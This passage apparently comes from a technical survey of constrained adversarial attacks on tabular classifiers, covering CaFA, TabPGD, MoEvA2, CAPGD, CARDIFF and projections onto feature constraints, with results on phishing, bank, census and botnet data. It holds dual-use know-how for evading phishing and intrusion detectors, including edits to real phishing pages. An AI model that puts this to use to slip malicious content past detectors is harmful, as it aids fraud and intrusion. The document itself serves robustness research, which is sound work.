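Suppose a network calls a borrower risky when a score is above zero, and near one borrower the score is

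$$S = 0.3 + 3\,\Delta t - 2\,\Delta m - 2\,\Delta c,$$

where $\Delta t$, $\Delta m$ and $\Delta c$ are the changes in total debt, mortgage and card debt. The total must equal the sum of the other two. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the attack and the solver produce these rows:

| Row | $\Delta t$ | $\Delta m$ | $\Delta c$ | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
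| After PGD | −0.364 | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.50 | −1.76 |
| Nearest valid row to PGD's output | −0.081 | −0.040 | −0.040 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Best valid row in the budget | −0.408 | −0.204 | −0.204 | 0.50 | −0.11 |

PGD lowers the total while raising the parts that add up to it, which is impossible for a real borrower. The solver fixes this inconsistency, but doing so also reverses 96% of the drop in the score. The model again classifies the borrower as risky, even though the budget allows a valid row that the model would misclassify.

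The same happens for any linear score and linear equalities. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the gradient and the surface of valid rows. The valid row nearest to PGD's output achieves $\cos^2\theta$ of PGD's drop in the score, while the best valid row achieves $\cos\theta$. Here $\cos\theta$ is about 0.2, so the shares are 4% and 20%. The relative gap widens as the gradient turns away from the valid surface. It was probably wide on CTU-13, where 324 frozen features and 360 relations leave few directions in which a row can move.

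The repaired row in the example uses only a fifth of the budget. Multiplying its change by five gives the best valid row with almost no extra computation. For a real network, this scaling only approximates the best row, and further gradient steps from the repaired row would be better. A single solver call at the end of the attack includes neither the scaling nor the further steps.

### How CaFA learns its constraints

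CaFA, a system by Ben-Tov and colleagues, also calls the solver at the end but changes the steps before it. It learns the relations from the training data as denial constraints, so the user doesn't need to write them down.

A denial constraint lists conditions that cannot all hold for a pair of rows. As an illustration, take a table of bank clients and the constraint

$$\neg\big(x_{\text{contacts}} = x'_{\text{contacts}} \;\wedge\; x_{\text{outcome}} \ne x'_{\text{outcome}}\big),$$

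which forbids two clients with equal numbers of earlier contacts but different outcomes of the last campaign. Some pairs of real clients break it. CaFA, however, fills in $x'$ with a particular training row. If that client had no earlier contacts and the outcome "unknown", the constraint becomes a rule about $x$ alone: a client with no earlier contacts must have an unknown outcome. Every client in the bank data obeys this rule.

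The learning runs once, before any attack:

1. A mining algorithm called FastADC searches the training set for denial constraints that hold with at most 1% exceptions. The tolerance keeps one malformed row from eliminating a useful rule.
2. CaFA ranks the constraints by their brevity, their support in the data and how often real rows violate them.
3. It keeps the best 5,000 and pairs each with the training row that makes it hold most reliably.

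Without the last step, each constraint would produce one rule per training row, or nearly 200 million rules for the bank data.

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the rules' completeness, the share of genuine test rows that pass all of them, and their soundness, the share of corrupted rows that they catch. Each corruption breaks a hand-written rule. On the bank data, the 5,000 rules reached 88.3% completeness and 75.1% soundness. A set of 3.5 million rules caught every corrupted row but also rejected 86% of the genuine ones.

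Nearly 12% of genuine bank clients break at least one of the chosen rules, because each rule tolerates a few exceptions and these add up over 5,000 rules. The share is 15% on a dataset of census records and about 5% on a phishing dataset. These rules are therefore not feature constraints in the strict sense, and some attacks start from a row that already counts as invalid.

### The attack before the solver

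TabPGD repairs integers and categories at every iteration. It scales each numeric step to the feature's range and limits the total change to 1/30 of that range. It starts from a random point within this budget and takes up to 100 steps, stopping as soon as the model's prediction is wrong.

Stopping the attack early keeps the row close to the original, so it breaks fewer relations. It also leaves the row only just past the decision boundary, where a small repair can push it back across. An attack could continue for a few more steps to gain a margin, but the row would then break more relations.

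Because the steps are so small, the rounding prevents changes to any integer feature that spans fewer than 1,500 units. If the software follows the published algorithm, only the random start or the solver can change these features.

An optional extension, CWL0, reduces the number of changed features. After each TabPGD run, it gives feature $i$ the score $g_i \delta_i / R_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient, $\delta_i$ the change and $R_i$ the range. It freezes the feature with the lowest score, runs TabPGD again and repeats this up to 30 times. On the phishing data, successful valid rows differed from the original in 2.1 of 10 features with CWL0, compared with 5.5 without it. The share of rows that were valid before any solver call rose from 19.4% to 49.6%.

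### How CaFA chooses which features to free

CaFA repairs the remaining violations with Z3, a solver that finds values which make a logical formula true. The formula combines the learned rules, the types and bounds, and the perturbation budget. Letting Z3 choose every feature would discard the attack's work, so CaFA frees a few features and holds the rest at their attacked values:

1. Check the row against the formula. If it passes, stop.
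2. For each feature, count how many rules its current value satisfies without help from any other feature.
3. Free the features with the lowest counts first, and let Z3 look for values for them.
4. Use binary search to find the smallest number of freed features for which Z3 succeeds, up to half of all features.

Counting the rules that each feature alone satisfies makes sense because a denial constraint holds as soon as one of its conditions fails. Suppose an attacked client has no earlier contacts but the outcome "success", which violates a rule. Freeing either feature could repair the violation. If the contact count alone satisfies 40 other rules and the outcome only 10, changing the outcome could break at most 10 of them, compared with 40 for the contact count. Binary search over the number of free features works because any solution with three free features remains a solution when a fourth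 is freed.

Changing fewer features in this step preserves more of the attack's perturbation, but neither heuristic uses the model. Z3 also returns any values that satisfy the formula, not necessarily the nearest, so this step is a repair rather than a strict projection. Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest adding cost and misclassification to the solver's objectives in future work. A simpler option is to generate several solutions with Z3 and keep one that the model misclassifies.

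### What CaFA achieved

Ben-Tov and colleagues used three datasets: phishing pages (10,000 rows, 10 features), bank marketing (45,000 rows, 11 features) and Adult census records (32,500 rows, 13 features). For each they trained TabNet and a plain network with five hidden layers. The plain networks reached accuracies of 94.7%, 89.0% and 86.1%, respectively. They attacked the plain networks in three runs of 1,000 test rows each.

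The solver had the following effect on the plain networks for TabPGD without CWL0. "Both" means that a row obeys the learned rules and fools the model, which Ben-Tov and colleagues call feasible success.

| Dataset | Fools the model, before → after solver | Valid, before → after | Both, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 99.8% → 78.5% | 19.4% → 88.5% | 19.3% → 67.0% |
| Bank | 77.1% → 54.5% | 10.2% → 56.7% | 9.9% → 28.4% |
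| Adult | 86.6% → 72.6% | 16.7% → 54.0% | 16.3% → 32.5% |

The repair lowered misclassification by 14 to 23 points but at least doubled feasible success. It also left many rows invalid (43% on the bank data) because Z3 found no solution with half of the features held at their attacked values. In most of these cases the original client was a valid row within the budget, so the failure came from the values that CaFA held fixed.

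The comparison with other attacks gives these feasible success rates:

| Attack | Phishing | Bank | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPGD, then Z3 | 67.0% | 28.4% | 32.5% |
| TabPGD with CWL0, then Z3 | 58.5% | 27.3% | 32.4% |
| PGD, then Z3 | 2.3% | 14.1% | 8.5% |
| CPGD | 3.4% | 10.9% | 25.4% |
| MoEvA2 | 43.5% | 8.8% | 20.5% |

Plain PGD followed by a solver did poorly, as it had in 2021. But PGD ran here with a step of 1 and a limit of 100 for every feature, whatever its range, so its outputs could lie much farther from the original than TabPGD's. The table shows that the attack before the solver matters a great deal, but not how much of the gap comes from TabPGD's smaller budget.

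MoEvA2 performed far worse than in its 2021 results. One likely reason is that it now had to satisfy thousands of learned rules through one summed penalty. Another is that its starting population relies on the original row being valid, and many of these rows were not. On TabNet, CaFA with CWL0 reached 44.1%, 17.6% and 43.7% on the three datasets, compared with 37.3%, 12.6% and 30.7% for MoEvA2.

CaFA took roughly as long per row as plain PGD and was the fastest of the tested methods that handle relations. The solver took up a noticeable part of its running time, and CWL0 shortened that part. Ben-Tov and colleagues timed 500 rows one at a time, which favours the solver, since PGD can process a large batch in parallel. They still expect the overhead to make adversarial training with CaFA impractical.

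The CaFA paper also describes an attempt to build the attacked rows as real web pages, starting from 11 live phishing sites. For one site, this meant lengthening the address by one character, removing one digit from it and adding a "mailto" function in code that never runs. About 55% of the sites evaded the detector after such changes. The learned rules did not help here, as CaFA with the solver produced no more workable pages than TabPGD with CWL0 alone. The solver can enforce only the rules it is given, and the mining had missed subtle relations, such as two shares of links that cannot add up to more than 1.

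### Whether learned rules make a model harder to attack

Sheatsley, Beugin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, had already combined learned rules with a solver. They reported that up to 82% of the rows from standard attacks broke the rules and that enforcing the rules raised a model's accuracy under attack by up to 34%. They concluded instead that constrained domains are naturally more robust than images.

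They learned the rules with an algorithm by Leslie Valiant. It starts with every possible rule of a given form and deletes each one that some observed row violates. For two true/false features $a$ and $b$, the possible rules are

$$a \vee b, \qquad a \vee \neg b, \qquad \neg a \vee b, \qquad \neg a \vee \neg b .$$

A row in which $a$ and $b$ are both false deletes the rule "$a$ or $b$", and a row in which both are true deletes the rule "not $a$ or not $b$". Together, the two remaining rules require $a = b$. For features with more than two values, each rule lists some allowed values per feature, and a row satisfies the rule if at least one feature has a listed value.

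The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features and values, so continuous features have to be grouped into clusters first. The full set of surviving rules would also reject nearly everything outside the training data, so Sheatsley and colleagues used the most permissive set. This gives the attacker as much freedom as possible, so any remaining robustness should be a cautious estimate.

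"On the Robustness of Domain Constraints" repairs a row with an adapted version of DPLL, a classic algorithm that builds a solution one value at a time and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. The adapted version changes features until the row obeys the rules or a budget runs out. The paper also introduces an attack called CSP, which changes few features and so makes the repair easier.

Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the test on the phishing data with Valiant's rules in place of denial constraints:

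| Attack | Valid | Valid and fools the model |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, as Sheatsley and colleagues published it | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| CSP, as Sheatsley and colleagues published it | 100% | 60.0% |
| The same PGD, rebuilt by Ben-Tov and colleagues | 89.4% | 32.4% |
| PGD with tuned settings | 100% | 67.1% |
| CaFA | 100% | 87.6% |

CaFA also reached 87.8% on the bank data and 83.2% on Adult. Even without access to the rules, it reached 77.7% on the phishing data, so the solver added only about ten points. Ben-Tov and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to steps scaled to each feature and to the small number of features the solver changes. The comparison with the published figures is loose because no code for the earlier attacks was available and the rebuilt PGD reached barely half of its published rate.

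The result undercuts the 2021 conclusion, because a stronger attack found valid rows that the earlier ones had missed. But it does not show that constraints fail to hinder attacks, because Valiant's rules are weak. On the bank data, the 51,000 surviving rules caught only 7.9% of corrupted rows. When Ben-Tov and colleagues used better denial constraints on the same data, CaFA's feasible success fell from about 78% to about 30%. Some of that fall may reflect a weak attack, as CPGD's failure on CTU-13 did.

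Sheatsley had reached a different conclusion a year earlier. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020), attacks that followed extracted rules still caused misclassification in more than 95% of cases. Even an attacker who could change only five randomly chosen features succeeded about half the time. Adding a rule can never make a model easier to attack, but it is unclear how much protection a given set of rules provides, and estimates have changed with each new attack.

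### CaFA as a test for kernel machines

Researchers now also use CaFA to compare kinds of models. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, studied classifiers that predict from a weighted sum of a row's similarities to the training rows. They compared a basic kernel machine and a recursive feature machine, which also learns which features matter for similarity, with an ordinary neural network. At a budget of 0.03, close to CaFA's own 1/30, they report these accuracies:

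| Dataset | Stage | Neural network | Basic kernel machine | Recursive feature machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | No attack | 94.8% | 92.6% | 95.2% |
| Phishing | Before solver | 46.7% | 44.3% | 60.6% |
| Phishing | After solver | 38.1% | 36.8% | 56.4% |
| Bank | No attack | 87.8% | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| Bank | Before solver | 89.5% | 90.5% | 79.9% |
| Bank | After solver | 80.8% | 85.6% | 66.2% |
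| Adult | No attack | 84.3% | 72.4% | 80.8% |
| Adult | Before solver | 69.6% | 55.6% | 39.2% |
| Adult | After solver | 61.3% | 45.4% | 33.7% |

Yadav and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for kernel machines on the phishing and bank data and for the neural network on Adult. But on each of the phishing and bank datasets, only one of the two kernel machines beats the network at this budget.

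The accuracies count only the rows that obey the learned rules at each stage, and this set of rows differs between models. The network's accuracy on the bank data can therefore be higher after an attack than before it, and the figures are not robust accuracies. In all 27 combinations of dataset, model and budget, accuracy was lower after the solver than before, so the rows the solver made valid fooled the model more often than those that were already valid.

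The attack also seems to have been much weaker than in the original experiments. The rates that Ben-Tov and colleagues report for the bank data imply that their network classified only about 3% of the valid rows correctly before the solver ran and 50% afterwards, compared with 89.5% and 80.8% here. The gap is similar on Adult. The networks and the learned rules may differ, but a gap this large makes the ranking of the models tentative.

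### Keeping the largest valid change

Alhussien, Agrawal and Aleroud (2025), in *Augmented Tabular Adversarial Evasion Attacks with Constraint Satisfaction Guarantees*, aim for the largest valid change instead of the nearest valid row. Their algorithm, TCGE, works with existing unconstrained attacks and applies as much of the perturbation as the constraints allow, including linear and non-linear relations. They tested it in four domains, with and without attacker knowledge of the model, and report that it outperformed a specialised attack for tabular data without adding much running time.

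In the debt example, such a rule would prefer a valid row at distance 0.50 to one at 0.10, if it moves in a useful direction. Alhussien and colleagues say the outputs are guaranteed to be both valid and evasive. An algorithm can guarantee validity by falling back on the original row, but it cannot guarantee evasion for every row, because some rows have no valid neighbour within the budget that fools the model.

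## Constraints that have no cheap projection

A solver can search for a valid row under almost any rule, but the time it needs depends on the kind of rule. Linear rules over continuous features give a convex set, in which the nearest valid row is easy to find. Whole-number features, if-then rules and non-linear formulas usually give a non-convex set, in which finding the nearest valid row can take far too long. An attack may still find some valid row with little computation.

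A repair is useful only if it reaches a valid row that keeps part of the attack's change. Reaching just any valid row is trivial, because the attack can always return to the original.

### Whole numbers tied by linear rules

It is easy to project onto whole numbers with a fixed sum. Suppose three connection counts must add up to 10 and the attack produces 2.4, 3.3 and 4.3. Rounding down gives 2, 3 and 4, which is one connection short. Adding it to the count with the largest fractional part gives (3, 3, 4), the nearest valid row.

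This method fails when the weights are unequal. Suppose a port carries packets of 300 and 500 bytes, and the total must stay at 3,100 bytes. The original row has 2 small and 5 large packets, and the attack moves it to 4.6 and 3.44, which still totals 3,100 bytes. Rounding to 5 and 3 gives only 3,000. Apart from the original, the only valid row is (7, 2), at a distance of 2.80 from the attack's output.

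An attack can find that row by rounding the multiple of a whole-number step instead of rounding each feature. The smallest whole-number step that preserves the total is (5, −3), and the attack's change is 0.52 times this step. Rounding 0.52 to 1 gives the row (7, 2). With several such steps, rounding each multiple still satisfies the equalities, but the result can be far from the nearest valid row. For example, the steps (1, 0) and (3, 1) together reach every pair of whole numbers. A change of (1.6, 0.4) is 0.4 times each step, so both multiples round to zero and the row does not move, although the change (2, 0) is 0.57 away.

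The whole-number rows that satisfy a set of linear equalities form a lattice, a regular grid that may be skewed. Finding the lattice point nearest to a given point is called the closest vector problem. It is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

Adding inequalities and continuous features turns the task into a mixed-integer quadratic program, which solvers handle with branch and bound. They first solve the problem without the whole-number requirement. If an integer feature comes out as 4.3, for instance, they split the problem into one where it is at most 4 and one where it is at least 5, and solve each. They drop any subproblem that cannot contain a better row than the best found so far. In the worst case, the number of subproblems doubles with every integer feature.

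In the 2021 experiment, Gurobi returned a valid row within the budget for all 389 botnet rows, so the worst case did not arise. The two equalities in CTU-13 only compare sums of packet counts, so distributing the remainder could restore either equality taken alone.

### If-then rules

Half of the 14 relations in the URL data have the form "if $a$ exceeds 0, then $b$ exceeds 0", such as the rule that an address containing "http" must contain a slash. If $b$ could take any positive value, a row that breaks the rule would have no nearest valid row. For the row (0.4, 0), (0.4, 0.01) is valid, but (0.4, 0.001) is also valid and closer, and so on. Since $b$ is a count, "exceeds 0" means "is at least 1", and the rule becomes "$a = 0$ or $b \ge 1$".

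The valid rows now consist of two convex pieces. Their union is not convex, because (0, 0) and (1, 1) are valid but their midpoint is not. The exact projection moves the row to each piece and keeps the closer result:

| Attack output $(a, b)$ | Set $a$ to 0 | Raise $b$ to 1 | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.2) | (0, 0.2), distance 0.4 | (0.4, 1), distance 0.8 | (0, 0.2) |
| (1, 0.7) | (0, 0.7), distance 1.0 | (1, 1), distance 0.3 | (1, 1) |

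Each additional rule can double the number of pieces, so seven rules can give 128 and thirty can give more than a billion. If no two rules share a feature, the attack can settle each rule separately, and seven rules need only seven comparisons. Shared features link the choices, since one added slash may satisfy several rules at once. If every rule has the form "if this count is positive, so is that one", the problem is still manageable, because the best combination of choices is a minimum cut in a network, which fast algorithms can find.

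With other "or" rules, finding a valid row is easy but finding the nearest one is NP-hard. Suppose there are many pairs of 0/1 features, and at least one feature in each pair must equal 1. Setting every feature to 1 satisfies all the rules. But if the attack outputs all zeros, finding a nearest valid row means changing as few features as possible to 1 so that every pair contains at least one of them. This is the vertex cover problem.

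### Ratios and products

Recomputing a ratio from its inputs gives a valid row immediately. The nearest valid row is harder to find because the rows that satisfy $r = p/q$ form a curved surface. Suppose an attack produces $p = 0$, $q = 3$ and $r = 3$, in units that need no rescaling:

| Row | $p$ | $q$ | $r$ | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed ratio | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Nearest row with a high ratio | 1 | 0.38 | 2.62 | 2.83 |
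| Nearest row with a high denominator | 1 | 2.62 | 0.38 | 2.83 |
| Point between the two | 1.47 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 2.92 |

Two rows tie for nearest. The one with the higher ratio would be closer if the attack had produced a ratio of 3.1, and the other would be closer at 2.9, so two almost identical attack outputs can project to rows more than 3 units apart. A solver that starts with $q = r$ can also stop at the stationary point between the two tied rows, which does not minimize the distance. Recomputing the ratio moves the row only 6% farther than the exact projection.

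For a single ratio, the projection reduces to one equation in one unknown, so an attack can list the solutions and compare them. Several formulas that share features need a general non-linear solver, which replaces each formula with its tangent plane at the current row, projects onto the planes and repeats. This usually reaches a valid row, but not necessarily the nearest one. Ties for the nearest valid row disappear close to the surface, so an attack that projects after every small step will rarely meet them.

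Some ratio rules only look non-linear. The limit of 1,500 bytes per packet is a non-linear rule if written as bytes divided by packets, but multiplying by the packet count gives

$$\text{bytes} - 1500 \times \text{packets} \le 0,$$

which is a half-space with a one-line projection. This may explain why Simonetto and colleagues counted 34 non-linear relations in CTU-13 in 2021 and called all 360 linear in 2024, though neither paper lists which relations are the 34.

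### Minimum, average and maximum of underlying records

Statistics computed from the same records can pass every check on their order and range and still be impossible for the attacker to produce. The earlier port had 15 connections of 100 to 400 bytes and 3,000 bytes in total. Suppose an attack that may only add connections produces a row with 16 connections, a minimum of 50 bytes, a maximum of 600 and a total of 3,650. The average of 228 is within the limits for 16 records, but the row is impossible because the one added connection cannot have both 50 and 600 bytes.

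Simulating the records repairs the row. Adding two connections of 50 and 600 bytes gives 17 connections, the same total of 3,650 bytes and an average of 215.

Finding the nearest valid row requires a search. If the attack fixes the number of added connections and whether the minimum and maximum change, the remaining rules are linear. An exact method therefore solves up to four small quadratic programs for each number of connections it tries. This is practical for one port, but when rules compare totals across ports, the attack can't search each port separately.

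### Rules known only through a checker

Sometimes the attacker has no formula for the constraint, only a program that accepts or rejects a row. Simonetto and colleagues (2021) describe genetic attacks on malware detectors for PDF and program files. These attacks had to run each altered file through such a checker.

If the constraint check returns only yes or no, the attack can search the line between the original row and its own output. Bisection finds an accepted row next to a rejected one in 10 to 20 queries. If the set of valid rows is not convex, a better accepted row may lie closer to the attack's output.

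Bisection fails on equality constraints. If total debt must equal the sum of its parts and the attack has broken that sum, every row on the line except the original is invalid, so bisection returns the original. The checker also gives no search direction. MOEVA, the genetic algorithm from earlier sections, avoids this problem because it receives the size of each violation.

### CTU-13 as a test case

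The choice of attack can matter a lot when a dataset has many relations, as CTU-13 does. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues tested five networks on CTU-13 with CAPGD, MOEVA and BF*. BF* searches a graph of altered rows and accounts for feature types but not relations. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, with an L2 budget of 0.5 and 100 generations for MOEVA.

| Network | No attack | CAPGD | BF* | MOEVA |
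|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| RLN | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.5 | 94.0 |
| VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 |
| STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 13.0 | 0.0 |

With 1,000 generations, the accuracy of RLN and VIME under attack also fell to zero, while TabTransformer and STG remained robust. Running more CAPGD iterations did not change the combined attack's results. MOEVA had also needed long searches on this dataset in 2021, when its success rate rose from 12.9% after 100 generations to 99.5% after 500.

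#### Why CAPGD failed

The difficulty of the constraints may be part of the cause, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since most of them are linear and Gurobi repaired every row in 2021. Stronger evidence comes from BF*, an attack that ignores relations but still found valid rows that fool TabNet for most of the botnet traffic. It probably succeeded because it changes few features and so breaks few relations, whereas CAPGD can change up to 432 mutable features in one step.

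A more likely cause is that CAPGD's repair cannot fix the two sum equalities, because neither has a single feature to overwrite. Penalties rarely reach exact equality, and one broken equality makes the whole row invalid. This would explain why CAPGD fails on every row for all five networks but works on the URL data, where the relations described are inequalities and if-then rules. The ablation that removed the repair could not test this, because the full attack already failed on every row.

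Flat gradients could also be responsible. If a network is extremely confident, small changes to the row barely affect its loss, and the gradient may vanish or point in an arbitrary direction. In 2021, plain PGD fooled a CTU-13 network on every row, so that network had useful gradients. However, that attack had a budget of 4 instead of 0.5, and the 2024 networks are different. Simonetto and colleagues do not report an unconstrained attack on those five networks.

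The 2021 explanation, that hundreds of penalty gradients conflict with each other, also fits the results. The published figures are not enough to distinguish this explanation from the missing repair or flat gradients. Running PGD without constraints on the same five networks would show whether their gradients are useful, and running CAPGD with a projection onto the two sum equalities would test the effect of the missing repair.

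Attack success also depends on the model. In 2021, under the same constraints, the genetic algorithm succeeded on every botnet row against a neural network but on only 5.4% against a random forest. TabTransformer and STG may be robust at this budget, or they may only resist the attacks that researchers have tried. Raising the budget tenfold, to 5, lowered TabTransformer to 86.5% under the combined attack and left STG at 95.3%.

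### Adding awkward rules as a defence

Simonetto and colleagues also turned the problem around in 2021 by adding rules that attacks would find difficult. They took pairs of important mutable features and gave the table a new 0/1 feature for each pair:

$$f_e = (\hat f_1 \le x_1) \oplus (\hat f_2 \le x_2),$$

where $\hat f_1$ and $\hat f_2$ are the averages in the training data and $\oplus$ means "exactly one of the two is true". An attacked row must have the value of $f_e$ that this formula gives. The formula has no useful gradient, because its value jumps at the averages and is flat elsewhere.

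On LCLD, the added features cut CPGD's success rate against a neural network from 9.85% to zero and the genetic algorithm's from 97.5% to 80.4%. On CTU-13, the genetic algorithm's success rate fell from 100% to zero.

Yet recomputing $f_e$ would satisfy the rule at once, so some of this protection may come from attacks that do not recompute it. On LCLD the restriction is real, because the perturbation budget was 0.2 and changing a 0/1 feature moves the row by 1. The attacker therefore cannot change $f_e$, and can move a loan across one average only by also moving it across the other. On CTU-13 the budget was 4, which is enough to flip several added features, so the drop to zero is weaker evidence of the model's true robustness.

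### Substitutes for an exact projection

#### The disjunctive layer

Stoian and Giunchiglia's layer for synthetic data handles linear rules joined by "or". In one of their examples, a feature $x_5$ must be at least $x_1$, at most $x_4$ and, if it exceeds $x_2$, at least $x_3$. When $x_1, \dots, x_4$ are 1, 2, 4 and 6, $x_5$ can be from 1 to 2 or from 4 to 6. The layer moves 2.7 down to 2 and 3.5 up to 4, the nearest allowed values.

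With several features, the layer sets their values in a chosen order, using extra rules derived in advance. The linear layer described earlier does the same, but here the derived rules can also contain "or". In the example, $x_1$ must not exceed $x_4$, and either $x_1 \le x_2$ or $x_3 \le x_4$ must hold. The number of derived rules can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of original rules.

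The layer's output is always valid, but it is the nearest valid row only when the rules involve a single feature. For the if-then example (0.4, 0.2), settling $a$ first keeps it at 0.4 and raises $b$ to 1, a distance of 0.8. Settling $b$ first keeps it at 0.2 and lowers $a$ to 0, a distance of 0.4. An attack could run the layer inside the forward pass, since gradients can flow through it.

Stoian and Giunchiglia tested the disjunctive layer with five generators on five datasets, including URL and LCLD. Without it, more than half of the generated rows broke a rule in 13 of the 25 generator-dataset combinations. The older linear layer left more than half of the rows invalid in five combinations, and the disjunctive layer left no invalid rows. It added 0.04 to 0.08 seconds per 1,000 rows. Nobody appears to have used it in an attack, and it cannot handle nonlinear formulas such as the loan installment.

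#### Diffusion-based refinement

*Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues, 2025) repairs rows with a diffusion model, which learns what realistic data looks like by learning to remove noise added to real examples. The method, CARDIFF, runs the denoising steps without randomness and, after each one, moves the row in the direction that reduces the constraint violation fastest. The attack alternates a few PGD steps with a few of these refinement steps.

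The learned model can help where gradient descent stops too early. On a two-dimensional test surface with several valleys, gradient descent often ended in a shallow valley, while the diffusion steps reached the deepest one. The diffusion steps failed when the starting point was too far from the training data.

On LCLD, Dogoulis and colleagues measured violation as the sum of squared errors over six relations:

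| Attack | Robust accuracy | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6% | 29.9 |
| CPGD | 51.4% | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8% | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8% | 1.8 |

CARDIFF had the lowest violation, but its average of 1.8 could come from a few badly broken rows or from small errors in every row, so the number of valid rows is unknown. The accuracies probably also count invalid rows as successful attacks. Plain PGD produced no valid rows on LCLD in 2021, so it should barely lower accuracy if only valid rows counted. CAPGD's violation is surprisingly high for an attack that recomputes the installment. The run may have left the repair off, or the errors may lie in relations that the repair does not cover.

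CARDIFF may not eliminate all constraint violations because of how it sets its step length. Dogoulis and colleagues set the weight on the violation close to zero, so the length of each correction depends on how far the row is from the model's estimate of realistic data, not on how badly it breaks the rules. An attack could finish by recomputing the formulas exactly. CARDIFF also needs differentiable constraints, so if-then rules require smoothing or a separate repair.

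#### Multipliers instead of projection

CAPX, the attack by Nishad and colleagues, accepts any differentiable rule $g(x) \le b$, including ratios. It adds a slack variable $\phi \ge 0$ to turn the rule into the equality $g(x) + \phi = b$. The best slack has a formula,

$$\phi = \max\big(0,\; b - g(x) - \lambda/\rho\big),$$

so the attack doesn't have to search for it. Here $\lambda$ is the rule's multiplier and $\rho$ the weight of the squared penalty.

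The multiplier removes the need for a very large penalty. Suppose the objective is to minimise $\tfrac12(x-3)^2$ for a feature $x$ that must be at most 1. A squared penalty with weight 10 alone gives 1.18. Setting the multiplier to the weight times the violation, 1.82, and solving again gives 1.017, and another round gives 1.0015. Each round divides the violation by 11 without raising the weight.

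This arithmetic assumes the problem is convex. With nonlinear formulas and a neural network, the method may converge to a poor solution or violate some of the rules.

#### Protocol rules in network traffic

Some if-then rules depend on a single category. In *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, the 2022 revision of the 2020 paper on constrained domains, Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues build their repair around the network protocol. They call it a primary feature because it limits the values of the others. The method allows a feature with a protocol if at least one training row combines the two. On NSL-KDD, this allows 112 features for TCP, 27 for UDP and 29 for ICMP.

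The attack changes one influential feature at a time, and the repair then adjusts the protocol:

1. If the attack has changed the protocol itself, keep the new one.
2. If the changed feature belongs to exactly one protocol, switch to that protocol.
3. If it belongs to several but not to the current one, switch to the allowed protocol that most helps the attack.
4. After any switch, set every feature that the new protocol forbids to zero, and limit later changes to features that it allows.

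For example, the attack may change the service of a UDP connection from TFTP to FTP, which exists only over TCP. The repair switches the protocol to TCP and clears the features that don't apply to TCP. An exact projection could compare three candidates, one per protocol, but it might restore the old service. The heuristic keeps the attack's change and adjusts the rest of the row to fit, much as the disjunctive layer does when the service feature comes first.

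In one run, Sheatsley and colleagues tried to make the attacks in 3,884 rows look harmless, changing about four features per row on average. The success rate was 99% or 100% for three of the four attack classes but only 4% for the fourth, attempts to gain administrator rights.

The repair cannot guarantee valid traffic. It checks each feature against the protocol but not against the other features, so it may allow a service and a connection flag that are each valid for TCP but never occur together. It has no rule for numeric relations such as totals and averages, and setting features to zero may break them. The learned rules can also be too strict, because they forbid legitimate combinations that are missing from the training data.

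### Difficulty by type of constraint

| Type of constraint | Valid row that keeps part of the change | Nearest valid row |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers with a fixed sum | cheap: round down and hand out the remainder | cheap: the same method |
| Whole numbers under general linear rules | cheap for equalities: round multiples of valid steps | NP-hard; branch and bound may work on small cases |
| If-then rules without shared features | cheap: move to either piece | cheap: compare two pieces per rule |
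| Many linked rules with "or" | disjunctive layer, if the derived rules stay few | up to $2^k$ pieces for $k$ two-way rules; NP-hard in general |
| One ratio or product | cheap: recompute | cheap: solve one equation and compare the solutions |
| Several linked non-linear formulas | cheap if recomputation has a valid order | non-linear solver, without a guarantee |
| Minimum, average and maximum | cheap: simulate the added records | up to four quadratic programs per number of added records |
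| Protocol rules | cheap: switch the protocol and clear forbidden features | cheap: compare one candidate per protocol |
| Rules known only through a checker | bisection, which fails for most equalities | no general method short of extensive search |
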